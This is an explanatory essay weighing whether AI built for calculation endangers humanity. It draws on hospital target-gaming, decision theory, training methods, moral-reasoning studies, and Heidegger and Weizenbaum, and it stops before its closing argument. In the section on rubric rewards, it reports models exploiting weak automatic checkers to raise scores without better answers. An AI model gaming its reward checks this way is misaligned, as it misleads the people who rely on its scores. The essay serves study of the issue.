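# Whether AI built for calculation endangers humanity: the main arguments on both sides

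## What calculative capacity is and what the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that used to need human thinking, such as playing chess, reading medical scans or writing software. Engineers build many of them to find good ways to reach a goal that a person has chosen. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this is dangerous for humanity. Some of them worry about what happens to people who hand more and more of their thinking over to calculation. Others worry that a very capable AI system might pursue the wrong goal and that nobody could stop it. Critics of both views answer that such a system is a tool with no goals of its own, or that it is too limited to threaten humanity.

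### Cutting a hospital's waiting times

Suppose a health service instructs an AI system to cut waiting times in its emergency departments. England's existing standard is that 95% of patients should leave the department within four hours, whether for home, a ward or another service. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that 74.9% did so in 2025-26. It also cites an official analysis suggesting that people who wait 12 hours or more are twice as likely to die within 30 days as people who wait two hours.

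One way to raise the percentage is to free beds on the wards, because full wards hold patients up in the emergency department. A search through the same figures would also find an easier way. Minor-injury units deal with about 97% of their patients in time, and major departments with about 61%. If more people with sprains came to the minor-injury units, the national percentage would rise without shortening anyone's wait in a major department.

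Human managers have found means of this sort without help from a computer. New Zealand introduced a six-hour target for emergency department stays in 2009, and Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, studied how four hospitals met it. At all four, staff sometimes stopped the clock on patients who were still in the department, or moved patients to short-stay units before the six hours ran out. One sign of this is that, at one hospital in 2011, 24% of stays between 360 and 369 minutes were recorded as exactly 360, when about a tenth would be expected. In England, hospitals kept arriving patients waiting in ambulances so that the clock would start later.

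Such targets can still be useful. Tenbensel and colleagues found that the gaming grew after the target had brought real improvements, and the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* urges the government to think carefully before changing England's target.

The waiting list for planned treatment is a less clear case. A name can leave the list because the patient has had treatment, or because a clerk has checked the record and removed it. The Nuffield Trust's *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* counts an average of 244,578 "unreported removals" a month over two financial years from April 2023, about 3% of a list of some 7.6 million. These names left the list without appearing in the hospitals' reports of completed cases. NHS England's *Unreported Removals Summary* (2026) describes them as similar in nature to the completed cases, and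 a record can be removed because the patient has started treatment. The list gets one name shorter either way, so someone has to check what happened to the patient to know whether the fall was a good thing.

A system that had only the four-hour percentage to go on might be very good at finding ways to change it and still be unable to tell the good ways from the bad ones. The National Audit Office found too little national measurement of whether patients get the right treatment at the right time once a hospital has admitted them.

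### Calculation, judgment, goals and agents

*Calculative capacity* is the ability to find effective means to a given end by inference, search or optimisation. Philosophers usually call it instrumental intelligence. *Judgment* is deciding what matters in a situation and which ends are worth pursuing. Ranking twenty ways to shorten a queue of patients takes calculative capacity, while recognising that a frail patient's recovery matters more than speed takes judgment.

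The two can be hard to separate in practice. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They also describe an adult who lets a small child win at chess, having seen that the point of this game is for both of them to enjoy it. A chess program cannot make that choice. Müller and Cannon consider this ability to step back and reflect on goals part of *general intelligence*, meaning broad ability across domains. Other writers use "general intelligence" for breadth alone, and much of the later argument depends on who is right. Müller and Cannon suspect a continuum, from strictly instrumental intelligence to an unlimited consideration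 of goals.

"Goal" is also ambiguous. A *functional goal* is an outcome that a system's behaviour steers toward even when circumstances change, whether or not the system feels anything. If managers close the short-stay unit and the hospital system begins sending patients to observation beds instead, short recorded waits are its functional goal. A thermostat also has a functional goal, in a minimal sense. A *desire* is an outcome the system itself wants or cares about. Watching the hospital system reroute patients would establish that it has a functional goal, but not whether it has desires.

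A *tool* works when a person uses it, and that person decides what happens next. An *agent* works toward an outcome over many steps, observing, acting and adjusting without anyone choosing each step. It needs a functional goal but need not have desires. The same AI model can serve as either. It can answer a manager's question about bed numbers or, with access to the booking system, reassign beds all night while the manager sleeps.

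### Expected utility

The standard mathematical account of choosing means is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. A *utility* is a number that stands for how good an outcome is. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

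EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an option, *o* is an outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the decision-maker takes the option, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. The rational choice is the option with the highest total.

For example, a hospital might be able to afford only one change. It could open a short-stay unit beside the emergency department, or hire a team to help patients go home once they are well enough, which would free beds on the wards. The table gives made-up probabilities, with two sets of utilities.

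| Option | Outcome | Probability | Utility if only the four-hour percentage counts | Utility if patients' recovery counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-stay unit | Works | 0.9 | 10 | 2 |
| Short-stay unit | Fails | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Discharge team | Works | 0.5 | 14 | 12 |
| Discharge team | Partly fails | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

With the first set of utilities, the short-stay unit scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and the discharge team scores 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 2 = 8, so the unit wins. With the second set, the unit scores 1.8 and the team 6.5, so the team wins. The probabilities and the arithmetic are the same in both cases. The result changes because someone chose different utilities, and the calculation gives no basis for choosing them.

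A program can work out some values for itself. If short waits are worth 10, then a free bed that shortens waits is also worth something, and the program can compute how much. But it derives that value from the value of short waits, which came from outside the program. Decision theorists acknowledge this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents the theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. In principle, an agent could revise its utilities as well as its beliefs. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher Olav Vassend, who sees nothing in the formal theory to prevent this and finds it puzzling that the literature has neglected it.

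Some critics within the theory's own field object that some goods may have no common scale, which matters in the hospital case. There may be no number of minutes saved that equals the indignity of a night on a trolley in a corridor. If there isn't, filling in the utility column requires a comparison that nobody knows how to make.

### Intelligence as success at goals

Expected utility covers a single choice. The best-known formal definition of intelligence in general comes from *Universal Intelligence*, by the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), who put it informally as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

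To make this exact, they have an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1. The agent replies with an action, and the next turn begins. One of their examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses "one" earns 50 cents a round on average. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count and adapts will do better. An "agent" here is anything that turns a history of turns into a next action, including a program that only plays chess.

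The measure adds up an agent's success over every environment of this kind:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the intelligence of the agent π.
- π is the agent itself, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is one environment, a rule that produces the observations and rewards.
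- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could in principle calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

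Simple environments therefore count the most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Under this weighting, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and badly in all the others. A crude learner that only keeps statistics on which actions have worked would beat it. No program can compute K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but cannot serve directly as a test.

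The weights are open to challenge. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any way of weighing all possible goals and environments on a single scale is arbitrary. They think that for any scoring scheme, someone could produce another that is about as plausible but gives a very different result. This seems right, and it is a reason to distrust any claim that one system is simply "more intelligent" than another. But they still understand general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments, and their account also does not consider whether the goals are any good.

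Legg and Hutter's formula measures an agent's success at earning rewards but does not assess the rewards themselves. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment supplies the rewards. One environment might reward an agent for every patient who recovers, and another for every patient recorded as having left within four hours. Success in either raises the agent's score, and only the length of the program that describes each environment could make one count for more than the other. Success in an environment that rewarded keeping patients ill would raise the score in the same way.

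Legg and Hutter chose this deliberately because they wanted to measure how well a system works. In their view, understanding, consciousness and emotion matter to that measure only so far as they change measurable performance. A system could therefore have a very high score and very effective functional goals while the question of its desires remained unanswered. They also point out that the framework would become meaningless if the agent had complete control over its own rewards, since the perfect agent could give itself the maximum forever.

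### How engineers make a current model

The AI models behind today's chatbots and software agents begin as large networks of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers after each batch to improve the predictions. Engineers then train the model on human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the algorithm makes the kind they prefer more likely. In a further stage, engineers give the model tasks with a reward, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass a test, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success.

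At every stage the score comes from outside the network, so the finished model need not contain a utility column like the one in the hospital example. Training gives the model tendencies to act in certain ways, and in unfamiliar circumstances these may or may not lead to the outcome the engineers were rewarding.

### The three arguments

The *flourishing argument* is the claim that reliance on calculation harms human judgment and human life, even if AI stays obedient. It draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's worry about "calculative thinking". Its proponents fear that people who leave their decisions to a calculator will stop asking what the decisions are for.

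The *optimiser argument* is the claim that a powerful system pursuing a wrongly specified goal could cause a catastrophe. It relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a system that is better at achieving its goals does not necessarily have better goals.

The *tool argument* is the claim that AI systems cannot threaten humanity by themselves because they have no goals of their own. On this view, any danger comes from the people who build and use them.

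The first two arguments are different claims, and either could be true without the other, though people often confuse them because both are complaints about calculation without judgment. If the hospital system worked perfectly for twenty years and did only what its managers asked, the doctors and managers might still lose the habit of discussing what an emergency department ought to do for people. The flourishing argument would then be right about them, although no system had ever pursued a wrong goal. Conversely, the optimiser argument could be right about a society whose members deliberate as well as anyone ever has, if one company there built a very powerful system with a badly chosen goal. Evidence that doctors lose skills when they rely on software is therefore not evidence that software will escape anyone's control. Even if true, neither argument would automatically establish an *existential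 risk*, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

The tool argument is a reply to the optimiser argument and does little to weaken the flourishing argument. For example, a satellite navigation device has no desires, but a driver who has followed one for years may still be unable to find the way home without it.

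## Whether AI development really concentrates on calculation

The flourishing argument and the optimiser argument both assume that engineers are getting better at giving AI calculative capacity without getting comparably better at giving it judgment. If AI's judgment is improving along with its other abilities, the optimiser argument is much weaker. The flourishing argument is somewhat weaker too, since handing a decision to a system with good judgment seems less of a loss than handing it to one that only calculates.

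### Rewards that a program can check

The best reason to believe the premise comes from the stage of training in which engineers reward a model for completing tasks. In one common method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a separate program compares the model's answer with a known correct answer and returns 1 for a match or 0 for a miss. Nobody has to read the answers, so training can run continuously on huge numbers of problems.

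*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

L(θ) = −E[verify(y, k)] + β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

- L(θ) is the number that the algorithm tries to make as small as possible, and θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers.
- y is the model's answer, k is the known correct answer, and verify(y, k) is the checking program's verdict.
- E[...] is the average over all the problems and attempts. Because of the minus sign, more successes make L smaller.
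- KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) measures how far the model's behaviour has drifted from that of a reference model, usually the one that training started from.
- β sets how much that drift counts.

Only the first term rewards the model for being right, and it requires a known answer. The guide lists the areas that can supply one. Algebra software and proof checkers can verify mathematics, and small test programs can verify code. A database can settle a factual question, and a game ends in a win or a loss. In a hospital, a program could check whether a schedule puts two patients in the same bed, but it would have no known answer to compare with a message telling a woman that her father will spend the night in a corridor.

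An exact checker also avoids the errors of a model that has learned to imitate human scoring, though a system can still find wrong answers that pass the test. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credit exact checking with strong gains in mathematics and coding. AI's older successes also came in tasks with a winner or a mark scheme. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, list chess in 1997, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the board game Go in 2016 and academic examinations by 2022.

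### Rewards for work without an answer key

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) write in *Imagining and building wise machines* that "if we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom." They describe several ways in which a real problem can lack a correct answer. The values at stake may have no common scale, as with the minutes saved and the night on a trolley. The choice may change what the person wants, so that their preferences when deciding differ from their preferences when living with the result. Or nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities.

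They also point out that wisdom lies partly in how someone reaches a decision, while training usually scores only the final answer. An answer can please a human judge for the wrong reasons, and training will still make the model more likely to give similar answers.

Engineers can and do reward such work. One way is through human feedback, since people can pick the kinder of two messages without being able to define kindness. Another is a *rubric*, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain or avoid. A rubric for the message to the daughter might give three points for stating the delay plainly, two for saying who will look after her father, and minus three for blaming the nurses. A second AI model checks the message against each item, and the weighted total becomes the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that the match-or-miss reward is the special case of a rubric with a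 single item. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes one system that gathers the criteria for each open-ended question from the web.

An answer may satisfy the items in a rubric without being good overall. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions, using one automatic checker to score the answers, then had a panel of three leading models from different families judge the results. With a weak checker, the scores rose a great deal, but the panel's judgments did not show the same improvement. The checker had given credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, or for a passage on roughly the right topic, and the models exploited these errors more as training went on. Stronger checkers reduced the problem but did not remove it. Even they sometimes favoured answers that judges without a rubric thought worse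 overall, because the answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

These were medical and scientific questions, which usually have a correct answer. Rubrics are unlikely to work better for tact.

### Tests of emotional skill and moral advice

What engineers find easy to reward does not settle what models can do. Much of the writing that a model first learns from is about feelings, quarrels and duties. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that researchers once expected moral understanding to need special methods, such as programming a moral theory by hand. Ordinary training on text followed by human feedback turned out to produce a good deal of moral reasoning without them. (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots.)

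Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave six models five published emotional intelligence tests, ten times each, in December 2024 and January 2025 (*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, 2025). In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker picks the emotion Alfonso most likely feels. In another, a colleague who has just lost his job begins to cry ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting, and the test-taker chooses from five possible responses. The models averaged 81% across the five tests, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original studies, many of whom were students. On the test of handling other people's emotions at work, the models scored 75% and the people 45%.

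ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, and 467 people took both the new and the original versions. The two sets were equally hard on average, which is difficult to explain by ChatGPT-4 having memorized published questions. But the two versions of some tests differed widely in difficulty. People scored 93% on ChatGPT's version of one test and 69% on the original, while on another test they scored 47% on ChatGPT's version and 68% on the original.

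A more basic reason for caution is that the test designers had set the right answers in advance, based on expert judgment or psychological theories. This turned tact into a task with an answer key, and anyone who accepts the premise would expect models to do well at such a task.

Studies of moral advice avoid this problem by asking readers for their opinion. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

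Some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. To avoid that problem, Meincke and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after that model's release. They also gave it a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, so that style would matter less. They recruited 100 members of the public, 69 business students and 18 scholars and clergy, none of whom knew who had written what. When asked to pick the more useful of two pieces of advice, participants chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The scholars and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

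In a second experiment with 642 people, 72.6% of choices favoured a human adviser when participants saw only the dilemma. The share fell to 53.2% when they could read both pieces of advice with the authors' names, and to 46.3% without the names.

Style may still explain part of such results. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without knowing which were which. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to its writing style. Asking readers what they find useful cannot fully separate good judgment from good prose, whether the writer is a model or a human columnist.

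### Noticing what matters

People who write to an advice column also do some of the adviser's work by leaving out most of what happened and keeping what seemed important. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested what happens without this help.

In the first experiment, six models and a group of laypeople answered questions about 12 scenarios from earlier research, and 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any of five measures, and four models did better at identifying the morally important features. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. On these, three of the six models did significantly worse than the laypeople at identifying the morally important features.

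The score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 0.14 to −0.35, so the chance that an assessor prefers its answer to the laypeople's fell from about 53% to about 41%. This chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−b)), where *b* is the source's score and the laypeople's score is set at 0.

This is close to a direct test of judgment, which begins with deciding what matters in a situation. But it is a small test of models from 2024 and early 2025, and the other three models did no worse than the laypeople. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers for each scenario, which favoured the humans. Professional philosophers did not do significantly better than the laypeople, so either expertise in ethics does not help people notice what matters, or this method is poor at detecting the benefit.

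*MoReBench* (2025) is a much larger attempt, with 1,000 dilemmas and over 23,000 rubric items written by 53 people with training in moral philosophy. It reports that larger models do not reliably reason better about these cases, and that scores in mathematics, coding and science do not predict how well a model does. If this is right, progress on checkable tasks does not automatically bring progress in moral reasoning, which is what the premise needs.

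However, the scores are hard to interpret because good reasoning can get a middling score. To check the rubrics, the *MoReBench* team had experts write good moral analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas. Two sets of these analyses averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1.

Zhu and Lazar object that the models and the philosophers had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis might include, while the models wrote an analysis. So Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the cases, and an automatic judge checked how much of the philosophers' rubrics the models' rubrics covered.

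| Model | Score of the model's written analysis (%) | Share of the philosophers' rubric covered by the model's own rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The last four models are very small, yet two of them covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Almost any language model can evidently list relevant considerations. The small models fall behind by about ten points or more when they have to write the analysis. This gap fits poorly with the claim that general capability makes no difference to moral reasoning. However, *MoReBench* mainly scored the models' intermediate reasoning rather than their final answers, so the two results do not strictly conflict.

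Zhu and Lazar also found that the models' rubrics contained more than twice as many unique considerations as the philosophers' did. They count this in the models' favour, but they also say that moral reasoning is not a matter of listing as many considerations as possible. A hospital manager who lists forty points about the short-stay unit still has to decide which three should settle the question. Their more telling finding is that 44% of the human rubrics broke *MoReBench*'s own rule against being too specific. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, so the test caused some of the models' apparent weakness.

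### Competence or imitation

Haas and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper in *Nature* that a model's good answers are not enough to show moral competence, by which they mean the ability to give good answers for morally relevant reasons. An account of the paper from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the authors works, gives the allocation of organ transplants as an example of a decision for which plausible advice would be too little evidence of this competence.

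*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three difficulties that Haas and colleagues raise. The first, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may be reproducing patterns from its training text instead of reasoning. The second is that moral decisions depend on many interacting considerations, so success in one case may not carry over to a slightly different one. The third is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints without holding any of them consistently.

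There is some evidence that models' moral judgments are unsteady. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted these judgments by more than 30%. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning more inclined to add up benefits and harms across everyone affected. The paper raises the question of whether models that are better at logic tend toward utilitarian reasoning because rights are harder to put into a usable form. If so, the emphasis on calculation would affect the content of moral advice as well as its quality. But the paper offers this only as a possibility, and two dilemmas are very little evidence.

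Kilov and colleagues use an analogy to make the case for imitation. A program that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematics questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. The analogy works well against tests that only reward agreement with popular opinion. It works less well against a model whose reasoning about a new case careful readers find sound, because people usually recognise competence in one another the same way.

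Part of the disagreement is also about what "moral competence" means. If it requires concern for others and responsibility for what one does, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* allows, then current models lack it however well they answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's values meet certain structural conditions, which is easier to test and doesn't require comparing them to a human standard. This kind of test seems more useful for assessing the optimiser argument than asking whether the model really understands, because the danger depends on whether the model still gives good answers in unfamiliar situations and whether it acts on them.

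### Training for character and wisdom

Some developers try to shape character directly. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution describing the values and character it wants them to have. A company that only wanted a better calculator would have little reason to write one. But a person or another model still has to judge whether a particular answer meets the document's aims, because there is still no answer key.

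Johnson and colleagues divide wisdom into two levels. The first consists of strategies for handling a problem, such as rules of thumb and stories about what might happen. The second, *metacognition*, is the management of those strategies: noticing what one doesn't know, looking for other viewpoints, and choosing between conflicting strategies. One of their examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because he knows the patient's history better. They think AI systems are especially weak at metacognition, and they cite the tendency of language models to invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance.

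They mainly suggest training a model first to recognise when a situation calls for, say, intellectual humility, and then to act accordingly. They also suggest rewarding a model for explaining its choice of strategy as well as for the choice itself. To measure progress, they would adapt tests of wise reasoning in people, using new, detailed dilemmas and human raters. They doubt that any test can replace experience, so they want such systems to be introduced slowly.

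These are proposals, and Johnson and colleagues do not report having built a wise machine. It is also unclear how much of what they describe is judgment about which ends are worth pursuing. Daphne's humility helps her reach a correct diagnosis, but the same skill could help a system with a bad goal pursue it more effectively. Balancing different people's interests comes closer to judging ends. Johnson and colleagues hope that wise machines would care about the common good because people with good metacognition tend to, but that link may depend on human traits that machines don't share.

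### Uneven abilities

The results above are easier to reconcile if AI ability rises unevenly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who reject any single scale of intelligence, call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning that AI systems combine abilities and failures in patterns that people rarely see in one another. A system may far exceed people at one task and fail at another that looks easier, sometimes within the same field.

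One of their examples comes from image recognition, where researchers can make a program mislabel a picture by altering it in a way no person would notice. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the program never understood the picture, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to experiments suggesting that it was responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Optical illusions also fool people, and nobody concludes from them that people lack general intelligence.

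They conclude from this that neither a bizarre mistake nor an excellent score on one kind of test shows whether a system has broad ability. People who do well on an IQ test may also have other abilities, but there is no reason to assume that the same abilities go together in a machine. By this reasoning, a score of 81% on the emotional-intelligence tests is weak evidence that a model would handle a distressed family well, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trouble with untidy scenarios is equally weak evidence that it had no moral judgment at all.

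The claim that AI developers build pure calculators is hard to defend, because models give moral advice that many readers prefer to a well-known philosopher's, and developers are trying to improve models' character. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that training favours work with an answer key. Engineers can check that work easily and exactly, while their checks on other work are harder and less reliable, so they can improve the first kind faster and with more confidence. New training methods could change this. The difference in training also doesn't show how far, if at all, judgment is falling behind, because nobody can measure judgment well enough. The hospital's managers could be fairly sure that next year's system would schedule beds better than this year's, but they would have much less evidence about whether it had become better at recognising when a patient ought to stay.

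## The argument that calculation displaces human judgment

Managers who cannot measure a system's judgment could make the judgments themselves. According to the flourishing argument, this becomes harder the more they rely on calculation, because people who can always work out how to do something get out of the habit of asking what it is for. Heidegger made this argument about the atomic age in 1955, and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made it about computers in 1976.

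### Heidegger's two kinds of thinking

Heidegger distinguishes two kinds of thinking in his "Memorial Address", a speech he gave in Messkirch in October 1955 and later published in *Gelassenheit*. *Calculative thinking* is what people do when they plan, organise or investigate. They take the circumstances as given and look for dependable results that serve a purpose. It need not involve numbers. Someone who plans the seating at a wedding to prevent quarrels is thinking calculatively. *Meditative thinking* is reflection on what something means. Heidegger compares the patience it takes to that of a farmer waiting for seed to ripen, and he says that anyone can do it by starting with whatever lies closest to them.

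Heidegger considers both calculative and meditative thinking necessary. He complains that people are giving up meditative thinking without noticing, because they do so much planning and research that they seem to be thinking plenty. In the summer of 1955, for example, eighteen Nobel laureates declared that science leads to a happier life. Heidegger objects that they never asked what had made it possible to release atomic energy. He attributes it to an attitude to nature that began in seventeenth-century Europe and has turned nature into "a gigantic gasoline station".

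In his lecture *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Heidegger calls this attitude *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing". It is a way of seeing in which everything appears as stock to order, store and use. People can become stock too, and his evidence includes his contemporaries' talk of human resources and a clinic's supply of patients. Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, describes technology in this sense, which is not mainly a matter of machines, as a historical mode of disclosure. This means roughly that in a given age things make sense to people in a certain way before anyone decides anything about them. For example, a kind hospital manager might read the morning's figures and see beds, flows and blockages, though nobody told her to think of a patient as a blockage.

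Near the end of the speech, Heidegger says that a greater danger than a third world war would come once the threat of that war had gone, because people might then accept calculation as the only way of thinking and throw away what makes them human. He admits that this sounds strange, and the ranking is hard to accept. He also says that thoughtless people keep the capacity for thought, as a fallow field can still bear a crop. People who had forgotten how to reflect might therefore learn again, which the victims of a nuclear war could not. The loss of reflection could still be serious without being worse than a nuclear war, and the rest of the argument does not depend on the comparison.

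### Weizenbaum on tasks that computers should not do

In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist's first interview with a patient, mostly by turning the patient's remarks into questions. Angus recounts in *Wisdom and Machines* (1979) that Weizenbaum meant it to solve a limited problem in getting computers to handle ordinary language, but many people took it for a general solution. The University of St Andrews' teaching notes, *Joseph Weizenbaum*, add that people wanted private conversations with the program and that therapists suggested automating therapy. These reactions shocked Weizenbaum.

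He responded with *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976), in which he distinguishes deciding from choosing. Deciding is computation, which a program can do once it has a rule for ranking the options, while choosing takes judgment. In the hospital example, working out the expected utilities is deciding, and setting the utilities is choosing.

Weizenbaum wanted to keep some tasks from computers even though he thought they might become intelligent enough to do them. *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) points to a passage in the book where he saw no way to put an upper limit on how intelligent a computer could become. His first reason for keeping these tasks from computers was that a computer learns about the world through different experiences from a human being's, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns. His second was the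 effect on people. He opposed psychotherapy by machine because he believed it would lead patients to see themselves as objects. He compared this with the way many surgeons, after years of cutting and sewing, come to see everyone, including themselves, as something to cut and sew.

Better AI weakens the first reason. Many readers already prefer a model's moral advice to a well-known columnist's, and a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing is less alien to human concerns than ELIZA was. The second reason still holds, because a machine therapist that never made a mistake might still teach its patients to think of a bad month as a malfunction.

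The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* retells a story involving no computer from Weizenbaum's book of the same name. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but felt that moral opposition was not enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. They assumed that only a technical proposal would count, a habit of mind Weizenbaum calls the "imperialism of instrumental reason".

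### Recent versions

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, applies the argument to the word "superhuman". At a conference in 2023, she asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio why he used the word for AI when it lacks empathy, conscious self-reflection and moral intelligence. Bengio asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. Vallor thinks this misses her point because, even if the brain computes, human intelligence includes much more than finishing tasks efficiently. She adds that people don't call cheetahs superhuman just for running faster than humans.

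She especially criticizes the definition of artificial general intelligence in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By that measure, playing with a child for an afternoon is not part of intelligence. She fears that people will start to measure themselves the same way, and that schools are already teaching children to produce the expected answer to a test question, as a machine would.

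Her point about the definition is good, but she gives little evidence that the word changes how people live. She reports that when she says a chatbot is only generating likely strings of words, someone in the audience will often answer, "But so are we." That person may believe this about the brain without it affecting how they treat their children. Her description of AI as a mindless calculator is also open to dispute, given how well models do on some tests of moral reasoning. The flourishing argument doesn't depend on that description, because people could lose the habit of judgment even by handing decisions to a machine with excellent judgment.

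Niclas Rautenberg (2026, *AI and Society*) considers AI the latest form of a very old drive to make the world calculable. He uses Heidegger to show how this drive turns human beings into stock, but he thinks Heidegger leaves out the economy. He therefore turns to Herbert Marcuse, a German-American philosopher who had studied with Heidegger. According to Lotz's *The origin of one-dimensionality* (2026), Marcuse turned Heidegger's analysis of technology into a concept of social domination. Rautenberg then asks who gains when everything becomes calculable, and his answer involves capitalist production. He concludes that AI calls for a political response, including from academics.

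A company that sells scheduling software has a financial interest in persuading hospitals that their problems are scheduling problems. But profit cannot fully explain why calculation displaces judgment. Some hospitals in New Zealand stopped counting waiting time while the patients were still waiting, and they did so to meet a government target.

In *The Metaphysics We Train*, the data scientist Heman Shakeri (2026) reads the mathematics of machine learning through Heidegger. He fears that the pursuit of human-like AI will lead people to turn themselves into "simulated machines" and treat their own values and anxieties as quantities to optimise. He admits that companies and bureaucracies did this long before AI, but he thinks a person, unlike an algorithm, can feel uneasy about it. A manager who uses an algorithm to schedule her staff may sense that something is wrong even while the schedule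 works, and her unease may lead her to question it. If he is right, something valuable is lost when she hands over the job completely, because nobody is left to feel uneasy.

### The argument in premises

These writers differ a good deal, but they share something like the following argument.

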